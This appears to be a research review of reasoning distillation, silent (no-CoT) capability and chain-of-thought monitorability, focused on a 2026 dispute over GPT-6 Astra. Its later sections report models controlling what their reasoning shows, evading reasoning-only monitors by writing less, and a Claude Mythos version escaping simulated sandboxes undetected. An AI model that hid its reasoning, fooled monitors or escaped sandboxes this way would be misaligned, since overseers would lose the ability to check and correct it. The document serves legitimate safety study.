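In 2023 several groups fine-tuned open models on ChatGPT's replies, and some claimed that the resulting models were nearly as good as ChatGPT. Gudibande, Wallace and colleagues tested this claim in *The False Promise of Imitating Proprietary LLMs* (2023) by training models with 1.5 to 13 billion parameters on tens of thousands of ChatGPT replies, mostly from conversations shared online. In blind comparisons, crowd workers rated about 70% of these models' replies as equal to ChatGPT's or better.

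The student models were no more accurate on benchmarks of factual knowledge, exam questions and programming than before the training, and adding more conversations didn't help. When asked how actor-critic learning algorithms improve on an older method, one student gave an overview, listed the differences and closed with a summary, just as ChatGPT did. But the student's answer was completely wrong, while ChatGPT's was mostly correct, and a rater without expertise could easily miss the error.

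Imitation worked much better on a narrow task. When Gudibande and colleagues trained a model only on ChatGPT's answers to questions about Wikipedia topics, about 6,000 examples brought it close to ChatGPT's accuracy on such questions.

For Orca, also from 2023, Microsoft prompted GPT-4 to explain its answers step by step and trained a 13-billion-parameter model on the explanations. Orca did much better on reasoning benchmarks than earlier student models trained on ordinary replies. But GPT-4 wrote these explanations for a reader, so they contained little of the trial and error common in a reasoning model's trace.

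Students can still learn the form of reasoning without the content. *On-Policy Distillation Teaches New Skills but Not New Knowledge* (2026) studied a method in which the student writes its own responses and the teacher's probabilities guide each token. A 4-billion-parameter Qwen3 model had to look up a series of numbers, each depending on the one before. When trained with the reverse KL objective, it always followed the step-by-step format but got most of the lookups wrong, such as 0135 instead of 8135. When trained with forward KL, it learned the correct numbers from the same teacher.

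Reverse KL mainly penalizes a student for writing text to which the teacher gives a low probability. Forward KL penalizes the student for giving a low probability to text the teacher would write, so the student has to learn facts it would never have produced itself.

### Learning from full reasoning traces

DeepSeek trained six smaller models, from the Qwen and Llama families, on about 800,000 responses. According to *DeepSeek-R1*, about 600,000 of these were reasoning samples. To collect them, DeepSeek had a model from an intermediate stage of R1's training answer each question several times, and kept only the correct responses. Math responses averaged about 6,100 tokens and code responses about 7,400. The other 200,000 covered tasks such as writing and translation, and some of these had no reasoning trace.

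DeepSeek also removed traces that mixed languages or contained long paragraphs or code blocks, so the students learned from tidier reasoning than the teacher normally wrote.

The table compares two of the students with their teacher, with GPT-4o, and with a 32-billion-parameter Qwen model that DeepSeek trained directly with reinforcement learning for more than 10,000 steps. LiveCodeBench is a set of programming problems.

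| Model | AIME 2024 | MATH-500 | GPQA Diamond | LiveCodeBench |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 9.3% | 74.6% | 49.9% | 32.9% |
| R1's student, 1.5 billion parameters | 28.9% | 83.9% | 33.8% | 16.9% |
| R1's student, 32 billion parameters | 72.6% | 94.3% | 62.1% | 57.2% |
| Reinforcement learning only, 32 billion parameters | 47.0% | 91.6% | 55.0% | 40.2% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 79.8% | 97.3% | 71.5% | 65.9% |

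The larger student beat the model trained with reinforcement learning on all four benchmarks, by almost 26 points on the AIME. DeepSeek concluded that distillation takes less compute to produce a good small model, though this doesn't count the compute used to train the teacher. Reinforcement learning can then improve the students further, as DeepScaleR shows.

Small models may struggle to discover long reasoning on their own. When DeepSeek first tried reinforcement learning on smaller models, including one with 7 billion parameters, the models began to repeat themselves as their responses grew and couldn't make use of the extra length. A different 7-billion-parameter model later trained with reinforcement learning scored 22.3% on the 2024 AIME, compared with 7.9% for the ordinary instruction-tuned version, but a model of the same size trained on R1's outputs scored 55.5%.

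These gains are consistent with the 2023 results. About three quarters of DeepSeek's samples were math or code, and Gudibande and colleagues had also found that imitation works on tasks that the training data cover well. The smallest student fits this pattern. It beat GPT-4o at mathematics but did much worse on GPQA's science questions, which require more stored knowledge. Full traces also contain the intermediate results that lead to an answer, so a student that learns to write them benefits from working in steps.

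*Where Did This Sentence Come From?* (2025) examined which parts of a distilled student's reasoning come from its teacher. It fed each of the student's responses back into the teacher, the original student, and the distilled student. If the teacher gave a passage a much higher probability than the original student did, the method attributed it to the teacher. These passages correlated with correct answers, which suggests that the students had learned more than a style.

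### Do students learn when to write more?

R1 writes more on harder problems. Hu, Peng and colleagues (2026), in *Hán Dān Xué Bù (Mimicry) or Qīng Chū Yú Lán (Mastery)?*, tested whether six models trained on its outputs do too, using the time people needed for each problem as a measure of difficulty. Across tasks such as arithmetic, syllogisms and judgements about causes, the correlation between people's times and the length of R1's traces averaged 0.64. For the six models, it averaged only 0.34. Instruction-tuned models from the same families, which hadn't been trained on R1's outputs, reached 0.53 when prompted to think step by step.

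The students trained on R1's outputs wrote about as much as R1 overall, but they only weakly tended to write more on the problems where R1 wrote more. Within each task, the correlation between their trace lengths and R1's was 0.32, slightly lower than the 0.39 for the instruction-tuned models.

Hu and colleagues blame supervised training, which gives filler the same weight as a decisive step. Reinforcement learning, by contrast, keeps long traces only if they tend to lead to correct answers. The researchers also found that the students used about 2.44 times as many tokens per correct answer as the instruction-tuned models, and concluded that students lengthen their output by a fixed factor regardless of the problem's difficulty.

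That conclusion is too strong, because the factor comes from a line fitted to averages, which can't show how length varies from one problem to the next. R1's students also write far more on much harder problem sets. The 7-billion-parameter student that Zhang and colleagues started from wrote about 15 times as much on the AIME as on GSM8K. Most of Hu and colleagues' tasks were easy for the students, which averaged 90% accuracy. The students seem to have learned to write more for competition problems than for school problems, but not to make finer distinctions among easy problems.

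Students also seem poor at choosing when to skip reasoning, since the ellipsis that Tu and colleagues used made them skip it about as often on hard problems as on easy ones. But their reasoning may be easier to turn off than that of models trained with reinforcement learning. Zhu and Li cite research in which the latter often reasoned despite an instruction to answer directly, while models trained on traces consistently followed it. Distillation can also pass on an explicit switch for turning reasoning on or off, as it did in the smaller Qwen3 models.

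None of this tests whether a student learns to skip written reasoning on the same questions as a teacher that decides for itself when to write it. Researchers could test this by distilling a model such as AdaptThink's and comparing which questions the teacher and the student answer without written reasoning.

### Learning from answers alone

Distillation can also teach a model to stop writing its reasoning. Yu, Xu and colleagues (2024), in *Distilling System 2 into System 1*, used the same model, Llama-2-70B-chat, as both teacher and student:

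1. The model answered training questions using a method that produces intermediate text.
2. The researchers kept answers that stayed the same across repeated runs, or when they changed the order of the options. They didn't use the correct answers.
3. They threw away the intermediate text and trained the model to give the remaining answers directly.

They applied this to four methods. For the letter and coin puzzles, the model first rephrased the question. For trivia questions with a misleading prompt, it first rewrote the prompt to remove the bias. To judge which of two replies was better, it scored them on several criteria and combined the scores. For GSM8K, it wrote an ordinary chain of thought.

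| Task | Direct answer before | With intermediate text | Direct answer after training | Tokens after training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Joining last letters | 30.0% | 44.5% | 98.0% | 26 |
| Coin flips | 56.1% | 77.2% | 75.7% | 50 |
| Trivia with a misleading prompt | 51.6% | 76.0% | 81.3% | 56 |
| Judging replies (agreement with people) | 32.0% | 49.1% | 58.4% | 4 |
| GSM8K | 7.6% | 52.8% | 7.1% | 18 |

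The training worked on four tasks and failed completely on GSM8K. The clearest success was judging replies, because the model went from writing about 2,100 tokens to 4, too few to write out any reasoning. In the coin task, the trained model still wrote 50 tokens on average, enough for a sentence or two of working. Much of the result for last letters came from the training itself, since the model reached 69.5% when Yu and colleagues trained it on its own consistent direct answers, without any rephrasing.

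The earlier argument about depth may explain the pattern. Rephrasing a question doesn't require a long calculation, and a network can score a reply on several criteria at once because no score depends on another. A GSM8K problem often needs several calculations in order. But the training data included only 7,461 GSM8K examples, and just 57% of their answers were correct, so the failure doesn't prove that the model couldn't have learned to solve these problems without writing out its reasoning.

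### Removing the steps gradually

Deng, Choi and Shieber (2024), in *From Explicit CoT to Implicit CoT*, got further by removing the written steps gradually. They first trained a model to write out all its steps. Then they deleted the first tokens of those steps from the training examples, trained the model on what was left, and repeated this until only the answer remained.

Their example is 12 × 34. The working adds 48 and 360 to get 408, with each number's digits in reverse order because this makes the sum easier for the model:

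| Stage | Working the model learns to write | Answer |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 8 4 + 0 6 3 | 8 0 4 |
| 1 | 4 + 0 6 3 | 8 0 4 |
| 2 | + 0 6 3 | 8 0 4 |
| 3 | 0 6 3 | 8 0 4 |
| 4 | 6 3 | 8 0 4 |
| 5 | 3 | 8 0 4 |
| 6 | nothing | 8 0 4 |

If x is the problem, y the answer and z₁ to z_m the tokens of the working, then after the removal of s tokens the model learns to minimize

$$-\log P_\theta(y,\, z_{s+1}, \dots, z_m \mid x)$$

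At stage 1, the model has to write the 4 in "48" without first writing the 8. It can still use all the later steps, so each stage requires it to do only slightly more inside the network than the one before.

Removing tokens can destabilize training, so Deng and colleagues reset the optimizer, the algorithm that adjusts the model's parameters, after each removal. In about 2% of cases they also removed more tokens than the schedule required, to prepare the model for the next stage. Results were worse when they left out either measure, removed tokens twice as fast, or started removing them from the end of the working.

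The table shows the accuracy of GPT-2 Small, a 2019 model with only 117 million parameters, on multiplication.

| | 4 × 4 digits | 5 × 5 digits | 7 × 7 digits | 9 × 9 digits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tokens of written working | 46 | 74 | 148 | 246 |
| Accuracy with written working | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Accuracy after training on answers only | 29% | 1% | 0% | 0% |
| Accuracy after gradual removal | 100% | 95% | 95% | 99% |

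The last two rows describe the same network, which writes no working in either case. Ordinary training failed to teach it to multiply silently, even though the network was large enough to do so. Gradually removing the written steps succeeded, so training can move at least some of them inside the network. The model still gets some help from writing the answer, because a product of two 9-digit numbers has up to 18 digits, and the model writes them starting with the units, with a separate forward pass for each.

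The method reached its limit at multiplying two 11-digit numbers, where GPT-2 Small's accuracy fell to zero if it wrote out none of the steps. When it wrote out some of them, it still got more than 70% right and ran four times as fast as when it wrote out all of them.

The gains were smaller on word problems. With about 378,000 training examples, Mistral 7B solved 68% of GSM8K with written steps, 38% after training on answers only, and 51% after training that gradually removed the steps. For Phi-3, a Microsoft model with 3.8 billion parameters, the figures were 74%, 28% and 31%. Word problems may be harder to internalize because, unlike multiplication, they need different steps in different orders.

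An earlier method, described in *Implicit Chain of Thought Reasoning via Knowledge Distillation* (2023), trained a student to reproduce the teacher's internal activations, the numbers inside its network, instead of its text. Another model learned to predict these activations from the question alone. The method reached 97% accuracy when multiplying two four-digit numbers but only 10% with two five-digit numbers.

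Much of the later work gives the model extra steps but passes vectors, or lists of numbers, between them instead of words. The extra steps avoid the depth limit of a single forward pass, but people can't read them. *SIM-CoT* (2025) describes two such methods, Coconut and CODI, and adds a training signal for each hidden step to make learning more stable. The published tests that Zhu and Li list for CODI used GPT-2 and a Llama model with 1 billion parameters on school-level math. These tests show that internal steps can replace written ones, but not how much of a leading model's reasoning could be done this way.

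### When developers publish only summaries

If a developer withholds its model's raw traces, others can train students only on the model's answers and any summaries the developer publishes. Students trained on summaries will probably write shorter reasoning, since R1's students came to write about as much as R1. They may also learn less about finding and correcting mistakes, because a summary that presents only the successful approach would leave those steps out. *DeepSeek-R1* makes a similar point about solutions written by people, which often omit the reflection and checking that a model needs to learn.

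A summary is also written after the model has reached its answer, and explanations of known answers can be poor training material. *Answer-Conditioned Chains of Thought Degrade Verifiable-Reasoning Distillation in Large Language Models* (2026) compared student models trained on two sets of model-written reasoning that differed only in whether the model writing the reasoning had seen the answer. Seeing it lowered the students' scores on MATH-500 by 16.2 points. Most of the drop came from traces that stated the answer early and then justified it. Telling the model to derive the answer first recovered about two thirds of the loss.

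Neither result comes from students trained on summaries, so they suggest the effect's likely direction but not its size. A faithful summary that keeps the steps in order might do much less harm than a justification written to fit an answer already chosen. R1's raw traces are public, so researchers could summarize them, train one student on the traces and another on the summaries, and compare the students' accuracy and how often each skips written reasoning.

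Developers can also alter the traces they publish to make them less useful to a student. *Hiding in Plain Sight* (2026) proposes targeting "thought anchors", the sentences that most influence the rest of a trace. In the paper's preliminary check, a small Llama model trained on traces from one of R1's students came to concentrate its attention more on the same sentences as its teacher did. If developers adopt such methods, published traces will become less reliable for human readers too.

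### Better answers, less reliable reasoning

Distillation can improve a student model's answers while making its written reasoning less reliable. *Better Accuracies, Worse Reasoning* (2026) found this by checking whether each step in a model's medical reasoning was factually correct before and after distillation. The student's traces were therefore a worse guide to why a diagnosis was right, even though its answers were more accurate. Hedging still helped distinguish better steps from worse ones within a trace, but it didn't reflect the overall drop in reliability.

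*Better Answers, Weaker Evidence Control* (2026) found a related problem when models answer from a document. After distillation, models gave better answers but depended less on the evidence in the document. Suppose a document says that a bridge opened in 1932, and the model answers correctly. If someone changes the date to 1937, a model that relies on the document should change its answer too, but a distilled model could still answer 1932. The paper calls this evidence bypass.

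Both studies show that distillation can weaken the link between an answer and the grounds for it, but they don't show whether a student inherits its teacher's particular omissions. To test that, researchers could put hints in the prompts, train one student on traces where the teacher mentions using the hint and another on traces where it uses the hint without mentioning it, and then check how often each student mentions new hints.

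Models can also learn from other models without anyone intending it. DeepSeek did not deliberately use synthetic data when it pretrained DeepSeek-V3-Base, but it found that some web pages in the training data contained many answers written by OpenAI's models. Training on model-generated data may affect more than accuracy and length, since OpenAI found that such data can make a model better at controlling what its chain of thought shows.

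## How much can models now work out without writing, and why is it rising?

In 2026, the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) tested whether models could solve competition mathematics problems without writing any working. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra solved problems that take a good student more than half an hour, while its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, solved only those that take a good student less than four minutes. Better pretraining explains part of the rise, but OpenAI and its critics disagree about whether it explains a jump of that size.

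### Testing a model that may not write

No-CoT capability is what a model can solve when it has to answer without written reasoning. To measure it, evaluators need problems with answers that a program can check, and they have to stop the model from working in text. The model has to begin its response with the answer, because even with the reasoning trace switched off, it can still write out its working in the response, as the AutoThink models did.

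Competition mathematics suits this kind of test. Every answer on the AIME is a whole number from 0 to 999, so lucky guesses are rare and the answer is too short to hold a calculation.

Evaluators also have to decide whether a model may write text with no content. Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research, an AI safety non-profit, tested this in *Recent LLMs can use filler tokens or problem repeats to improve (no-CoT) math performance* (2025) by putting filler, such as a row of numbers counting upwards, between the problem and the answer. Claude Opus 4.5's accuracy on fairly easy competition problems rose from 45% to 51%. LaMDA had gained almost nothing from its rows of dots in 2022, so some newer models have apparently learned to use extra forward passes even when the tokens carry no information.

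### From scores to minutes

A score of 45% means little unless you know how hard the problems were. Researchers therefore often convert scores into a time horizon, the human solving time of problems that a model gets right half the time. The evaluation organization METR introduced the method for AI agents in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (Kwa, West and colleagues, 2025), and it works in the same way for answers without written reasoning. It assumes that a model's chance of success falls along a smooth curve as problems take people longer:

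$$P(\text{correct}) = \frac{1}{1 + (t/h)^k}$$

Here t is the time a person needs for the problem, h is the time horizon, and k sets how steeply the chance of success falls as t increases. When t equals h, that chance is one half.

Suppose a model answers 100 problems without writing, 20 at each of five levels of difficulty. These results are made up:

| Time a student needs | Correct answers out of 20 | Odds of a correct answer |
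|---|---|---|
| 1 minute | 18 | 9 to 1 |
| 2 minutes | 15 | 3 to 1 |
| 4 minutes | 10 | 1 to 1 |
| 8 minutes | 5 | 1 to 3 |
| 16 minutes | 2 | 1 to 9 |

The odds drop to a third each time the solving time doubles, which makes k about 1.58. The odds are even at 4 minutes, so the time horizon is 4 minutes. Real results are never this neat, so researchers choose the values of h and k that make the observed right and wrong answers most probable.

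If a newer model solves 15 of the 4-minute problems and 10 of the 8-minute ones, and the rest of the curve shifts to match, its horizon is 8 minutes. A gain of 25 percentage points on medium-difficulty problems has doubled the horizon. The horizon can therefore grow by a large factor from more modest changes in accuracy.

The human times are often estimates too. In *Measuring no CoT math time horizon* (2025), Greenblatt had Claude Opus 4.5 estimate how long a typical AIME participant would need for each problem. He found a no-CoT horizon of 3.5 minutes for Opus 4.5, the best model he tested, and a doubling time of about nine months.

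A horizon of 4 minutes measures how hard the problems are for people. It doesn't mean that a model can do silently whatever a person can do in 4 minutes. Students spend much of their time on arithmetic and false starts, while a network can do much of the arithmetic in parallel and may recognize the type of problem at once. The same model could have a very different horizon on a different kind of problem.

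### AISI's figures for 2026

OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), the safety report released with the model in September, includes AISI's measurements of no-CoT horizons on competition mathematics. Astra's horizon was 30.9 minutes, almost nine times GPT-5.6 Sol's 3.6 minutes. If success rates fell with problem length as steeply as in the example above, Astra would solve about 86% of ten-minute problems without writing, and Sol about 17%.

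AISI warned that contamination may have inflated Astra's figure. A test is contaminated if its problems or their solutions were in the model's training data, so that the model can recall an answer without working it out. If the model in the example had memorized the answers to a fifth of the problems at every level, its fitted horizon would rise from 4 minutes to about 6, even though it was no better at mathematics.

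Contamination on that scale would be far too small to explain Astra's result. With the same curve, a model's horizon would rise almost ninefold only if it had memorized nearly half of the problems. That isn't impossible, since people discuss competition problems widely online, but Sol could have seen older problems too. To explain the gap between the two models, most of the leaked problems would have to be ones that Astra had seen and Sol had not.

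AISI also had little time for the September tests and couldn't complete its evaluations of Astra as an agent. It published fuller results in December. *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues, 2026) concludes that many properties that make models monitorable are weakening, some faster than AISI expected. 凤凰网 reports that in these results Astra's horizon was about 40 minutes, compared with about 6 minutes for the best model AISI had tested previously.

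The two figures for earlier models, 3.6 and 6 minutes, probably differ because they cover different models. The chart in the system card showed only OpenAI's models, while the December figure is the highest among all models tested earlier, which may include other companies' models. The change in Astra's figure from 30.9 to 40 minutes is harder to explain, and 凤凰网 gives no reason for it. AISI may have added problems, revised its estimates of students' times, or tested Astra under slightly different conditions. On the example curve, that gap is only 10 points of accuracy on half-hour problems. Both sets of results put Astra far ahead of every earlier model.

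AISI also tested how well models control what they write by telling them to leave specified content out of their reasoning. Recent models did this better than earlier ones, but still struggled to keep it up over tens of thousands of words. The models were told to do this, so the result doesn't show how often they do it unprompted.

In a third experiment, a monitor saw only the models' actions, as it would in a silent run. The models tried to break out of simulated sandboxes, isolated environments that restrict what a program can reach. In the weakest sandboxes, a prerelease version of Claude Mythos 5.2 with its safeguards turned off escaped without triggering an alarm in 45% of the runs in which it tried. The figure for earlier models was below 15%. AISI excluded the 64% of all runs in which Mythos refused the task. The monitor caught nearly every escape that needed the most complex actions.

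### What silent work looks like inside a network

Interpretability researchers, who study the numbers inside a network, have found that models can do more than one step within a single pass. In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025) asked Claude 3.5 Haiku for the capital of the state containing Dallas, and it answered "Austin" directly. The model could have memorized a link between Dallas and Austin, or worked out the state first and then the capital.

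To find out, Lindsey and colleagues traced features, patterns of activity that correspond to recognizable concepts. The word "Dallas" activated features for Texas in the earlier layers. In later layers, these combined with features for naming a capital and activated features for saying "Austin". The researchers then replaced the Texas features with California features taken from a similar question about another city, and the model answered "Sacramento". The model was therefore using the intermediate result to reach its answer, although the word "Texas" appeared nowhere in the output. They also found a weaker direct connection from Dallas to Austin, so the model was also using a remembered shortcut.

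Any reader could have seen "Texas" in a written trace. To find it inside the network, Lindsey and colleagues needed a specially trained model of the network's features and a separate experiment to check the result. They said their method gave satisfying insight on only about a quarter of the prompts they tried.

The example has two steps, and a student could answer it in seconds. It shows how silent reasoning is possible, but it is weak evidence about how Astra solves a problem that takes half an hour. Parallel calculation, memorized methods and guesses about the form of the answer may all contribute to solving a problem that long.

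### How better pretraining raises silent ability

OpenAI's November study of what affects monitorability tracked no-CoT capability and the model's control over its chain of thought. Of the four parts of model development it examined, pretraining and architecture mainly affected no-CoT capability, while reinforcement learning and model-generated data mainly affected control.

For pretraining, the study used perplexity, which measures how well a model predicts text it hasn't seen:

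$$\text{perplexity} = \exp\left(-\frac{1}{n}\sum_{t=1}^{n} \log p(y_t \mid y_{<t})\right)$$

The probabilities are the ones the model gives to each of the n tokens that actually come next. If each is one quarter, the perplexity is 4, as if the model were choosing among four equally likely tokens. A perfect predictor would score 1. OpenAI measured the perplexity of base models, which have been through pretraining only, and found that lower perplexity improves reasoning without a written trace.

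There is good reason to expect this, because much of the text in pretraining gives results without the steps that led to them. If a page contains "347 × 286 = 99,242", the model has to predict the digits right after the equals sign, without first writing out the multiplication. Each such token tests what the model can work out with no CoT, and a model that predicts these tokens better has a lower perplexity.

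Tokens that are the result of a calculation are rare, so large changes in silent reasoning ability can barely affect perplexity. Suppose that one token in a thousand is of this kind, and that a new model gives these tokens a probability of 50% where the old one gave them 0.1%. If nothing else improves, perplexity falls by only 0.6%. A model can also lower its perplexity without reasoning any better, by getting better at predicting names or punctuation. The link between perplexity and silent reasoning therefore has to be measured.

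In the LessWrong post *Hillclimbing perplexity is bad for chain-of-thought monitorability*, draganover (2026) collects evidence that a base model's perplexity correlates strongly with the finished model's no-CoT capability. OpenAI and Anthropic have both published perplexity scores. OpenAI has also published the relationship between perplexity and no-CoT horizons, and draganover urges all leading developers to do the same.

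A correlation across generations of models doesn't isolate the effect of perplexity. Newer models are often larger, with more layers and better data, and any of these could improve both perplexity and silent reasoning. This may not matter much for forecasting, because developers lower perplexity on purpose to make models more capable in general. In doing so, they will probably keep improving silent reasoning whether they want to or not.

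### Depth without more parameters

OpenAI's study also found that some architectural changes improve no-CoT reasoning. Recurrent depth, the technique that OpenAI uses in part of Astra, is an obvious candidate because it adds steps to each forward pass. Suppose a network has 10 layers at the bottom, 40 in the middle and 10 at the top. If information goes through the middle layers twice, it passes through

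$$10 + 2 \times 40 + 10 = 100$$

layers before the model produces a token, though the network still has the parameters of only 60. With four loops it would pass through 180. The developer can choose the number of loops, and in some designs can change it after training.

Extra loops affect a monitor much as extra layers do, because more of the intermediate results never become text. A model with a few extra loops still needs to write to solve long problems, but a large number of loops could remove most of that need, because the model would pass intermediate results from loop to loop as vectors. AI safety researchers call this kind of reasoning "neuralese".

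### Where control over the trace comes from

Chain-of-thought (CoT) controllability is how well a model follows instructions about what its reasoning may contain. A model with high no-CoT capability but little control could solve many problems without writing out its reasoning, but would tend to reveal what it was doing whenever it did write. If it also had control, it could choose what a reader sees.

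OpenAI reported in March 2026 that reasoning models struggled to control their chains of thought, and treated this as good news for monitoring. That had changed by six months later, when, according to the system card, the share of traces of 750 to 1,250 tokens that followed the instructions was 1.7% for GPT-5.5 Thinking, 16.1% for GPT-5.6 Sol and 60.9% for Astra. Comparing traces of similar length may understate the difference, because Astra can often do the same task with a shorter trace, and short traces are easier to control.

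The November study found that both reinforcement learning and model-generated data can increase control. OpenAI's research in March had found that reinforcement learning reduced it. Tomek Korbak, who worked on the question at OpenAI and co-wrote the November study, said in September that Astra's control had grown during reinforcement learning, which hadn't happened with earlier models.

In *An Alien Mind*, Pachocki (2026), OpenAI's chief scientist, suggests how training could have this effect without grading the reasoning directly. Models now train in complicated environments where they talk to people, work with other AIs and use tools in the middle of their reasoning. Developers have to supervise many of the messages models send along the way. Because these messages are mixed in with the reasoning, a model that learns to watch its wording in them may learn to do the same in its reasoning.

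Model-generated data may work through imitation. It can include reasoning that already keeps to a set style or follows instructions about its content, and a model trained on it learns to produce similar reasoning. Such data may also contain discussions of how developers monitor reasoning. This explanation is plausible but needs a direct test.

OpenAI calls no-CoT capability and control imperfect proxies for monitorability. A model that could solve a problem silently may still write out its reasoning, and one that could hide something may not tend to. The study nonetheless concludes that models will become harder to monitor through their chains of thought as they become more intelligent.

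### Astra's shorter traces

Astra brought these developments to public attention. *Astra is hard to monitor* (Zvi Mowshowitz, 2026) points out that Astra uses fewer reasoning tokens than Sol, so a monitor has less text to examine. At Astra's lowest reasoning setting, none, the trace is empty by design. OpenAI doesn't offer that setting to the public because it considers the setting of little use, so outsiders can't repeat AISI's measurement.

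Greater no-CoT capability should lead to shorter traces. In a calculation with 60 dependent steps, a model that can do 3 steps between written results needs about 20 written results, while a model that can do 10 needs about 6. Any penalty on length would shorten traces further, because written reasoning that adds less accuracy justifies fewer tokens.

Models don't always write less because they are more capable. In tests designed to make Astra evade monitoring, it sometimes got past monitors that read only its reasoning, partly by writing less. But OpenAI found no sign that it could hide long reasoning inside unrelated text.

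OpenAI disclosed the decline in the system card. Constantin (2026) notes in *Astra appears to think without showing its work* that Pachocki co-wrote the 2025 position paper that asked developers to measure and report such a decline.

### The dispute over the cause

OpenAI staff gave much the same explanation in public. Korbak attributed the fall in monitorability to a jump in model intelligence rather than to direct training pressure on the chain of thought or a change in architecture. He also reported that, across a few generations of models, a model's control over its chain of thought correlates strongly with its capability without one. Pachocki also said that the reasons for the decline did not depend on architecture.

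Mowshowitz accepts that capability is a large part of the cause but argues that something else must have changed too. He would have expected a no-CoT horizon of 5 to 9 minutes based on Astra's general capabilities, but AISI measured 30.9 minutes, between three and six times as long. Greenblatt's earlier trend gives an estimate similar to Mowshowitz's. Opus 4.5 had a horizon of 3.5 minutes in late 2025, and doubling that every nine months gives about 7 minutes by September 2026, though Greenblatt and AISI used different problems.

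Whether capability can account for that gap depends on what counts as capability. Mowshowitz bases his estimate on Astra's overall capability. If silent reasoning depends mainly on pretraining, a sudden improvement in pretraining could raise it much faster than overall scores. OpenAI's record of its own models' perplexity shows such an improvement. METR calculated in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (2026) that loss, the logarithm of perplexity, has fallen about seven times faster since early 2026 than it did from 2022 through 2025. A trend fitted to earlier models would then underestimate how much newer models can reason silently. This is the best argument for OpenAI's side, and Mowshowitz's post doesn't address it.

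Other companies have seen similar changes, which also supports OpenAI's case. Google DeepMind says its Gemini 4 Argon is less monitorable than earlier versions, according to 凤凰网, and Mowshowitz notes that Anthropic's larger Mythos models usually have more control over their reasoning than its Opus models do. A cause found only at OpenAI couldn't explain all of this. But the dispute is about the size of the jump, and none of the other models AISI had tested before Astra had a horizon close to Astra's.

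Contamination may explain some of the gap in the mathematics results, but it can't explain the rise in control from 16.1% to 60.9%, because knowing the answers to competition problems doesn't help a model follow instructions about its reasoning.

#### Was there pressure on the trace?

OpenAI says it didn't train directly on the content of Astra's chain of thought. Outsiders can't check this, and Mowshowitz mentions that Anthropic accidentally trained on its models' reasoning, so a developer can be wrong about it in good faith. He also notes that, in the system card, monitorability fell most in tests of destructive actions, sabotage and health questions, where a model might have an incentive to withhold its reasoning, and stayed close to Sol's level in several other tests.

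Indirect pressure could explain the pattern, but Mowshowitz also suggests another possible explanation, that tasks differ in how much written reasoning they require. If Astra can now do a sabotage task without writing out its reasoning, its trace will reveal less about the sabotage even if training never rewarded concealment. To tell the two explanations apart, researchers would need to compare harmless and harmful tasks that need equally long reasoning.

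Korbak's own finding makes it hard to rule out that training played a role. If control over the trace grew during Astra's reinforcement learning but not during earlier models' reinforcement learning, something about the training or the model's response to it was different. Pachocki's account of supervised messages blurring into reasoning describes indirect pressure. OpenAI denies only direct pressure, so its denial may be accurate and still leave out part of the cause.

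#### How much did recurrent depth contribute?

News of recurrent depth alarmed several researchers at Redwood Research. Greenblatt wrote that it might be the worst single development for AI safety so far, although he thought the amount of hidden reasoning in Astra was probably limited. Buck Shlegeris and Alex Mallen were mainly worried about where the technique could lead, because a company that has adopted it can add more loops later, and outsiders will find it harder to know whether its models are safe. These objections concern the architecture and its future, not how much it contributed to Astra's results.

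Pachocki replied that the depth of computation in OpenAI's current models, including Astra, is within a factor of two of GPT-4's. This rules out the most alarming possibility, a model that loops dozens of times before each token. Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind said he wasn't too worried about a model with twice GPT-4's effective layers, but feared a slippery slope towards many more.

A factor of two in depth may still matter. In He and colleagues' experiments with the cup puzzle, each doubling of depth nearly quadrupled the number of shuffles that small models could track without writing. Those models were trained only on that puzzle, and competition mathematics also needs knowledge and judgement that depth doesn't provide, so the figures can't be assumed to hold for Astra. But they show that a small change in depth doesn't necessarily have a small effect. GPT-4 is also the wrong comparison,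 because the jump to explain is from Sol to Astra, and Pachocki's statement doesn't give the difference in depth between those two.

The correlation with perplexity also doesn't show whether looping or better pretraining improved silent reasoning. If looping helps a base model predict text, it lowers perplexity as well as improving silent reasoning, so some of its effect will look like the effect of better pretraining. OpenAI could separate these effects by training two models on the same data, one with loops and one without, and comparing their no-CoT horizons at equal perplexity. It could also test how looping affects control by measuring control in both models at several stages of reinforcement learning.

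On present evidence, better pretraining is the most likely main cause of the rise in no-CoT capability, though recurrent depth and contamination may also have contributed to Astra's figure. The rise in control over the trace needs a separate explanation, and the evidence points more towards reinforcement learning and training data. Mowshowitz hopes that OpenAI has underestimated the other causes. A developer can remove loops or change how it supervises messages, but if greater capability alone reduces how much models need to write, every better model will be harder to monitor through its reasoning.

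## Does a shorter reasoning trace tell an overseer less?

Shortening a reasoning trace can make it less useful to an overseer, but how much a trace reveals depends only loosely on its length. In *Efficient Reasoning Training Does Not Always Harm CoT Faithfulness and Monitorability*, Lewis-Lim, Tan and colleagues (2026) trained three small models using three kinds of pressure to write shorter traces. In most cases, the traces became worse guides to how a model would answer similar questions. They still usually revealed when a misleading cue in the prompt had influenced the answer, unless the training had shortened them drastically.

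These results concern two different properties, faithfulness and monitorability, and researchers test them in different ways.

### Predicting a model's next answer

Nobody can directly observe what determined a model's answer, so researchers judge the faithfulness of a trace from the model's behavior. Mayne, Kang and colleagues (2026), in *A Positive Case for Faithfulness*, start from the idea that a faithful explanation of one answer should help a reader predict others. If a model bases a diagnosis on the patient's age, for example, a reader should expect a different answer for a much younger patient. Their test has four steps:

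1. A model answers a question and explains its answer.
2. A second model, the predictor, sees the question, the answer and a similar question. It guesses how the first model will answer the similar question.
3. The predictor guesses again, this time with the explanation.
4. The first model answers the similar question, which settles whether each guess was right.

The resulting score is the normalized simulatability gain (NSG):

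$$\mathrm{NSG} = \frac{a_{\text{with}} - a_{\text{without}}}{1 - a_{\text{without}}}$$

Here a is the share of correct guesses with or without the explanation. Suppose the predictor gets 65 of 100 guesses right without explanations and 76 with them. The explanations removed 11 of its 35 mistakes, so the NSG is 11/35, or 31%. A score of 100% would mean that explanations make every guess correct, and 0% that they don't help. If explanations instead lowered the number of correct guesses from 65 to 60, the NSG would be −14%.

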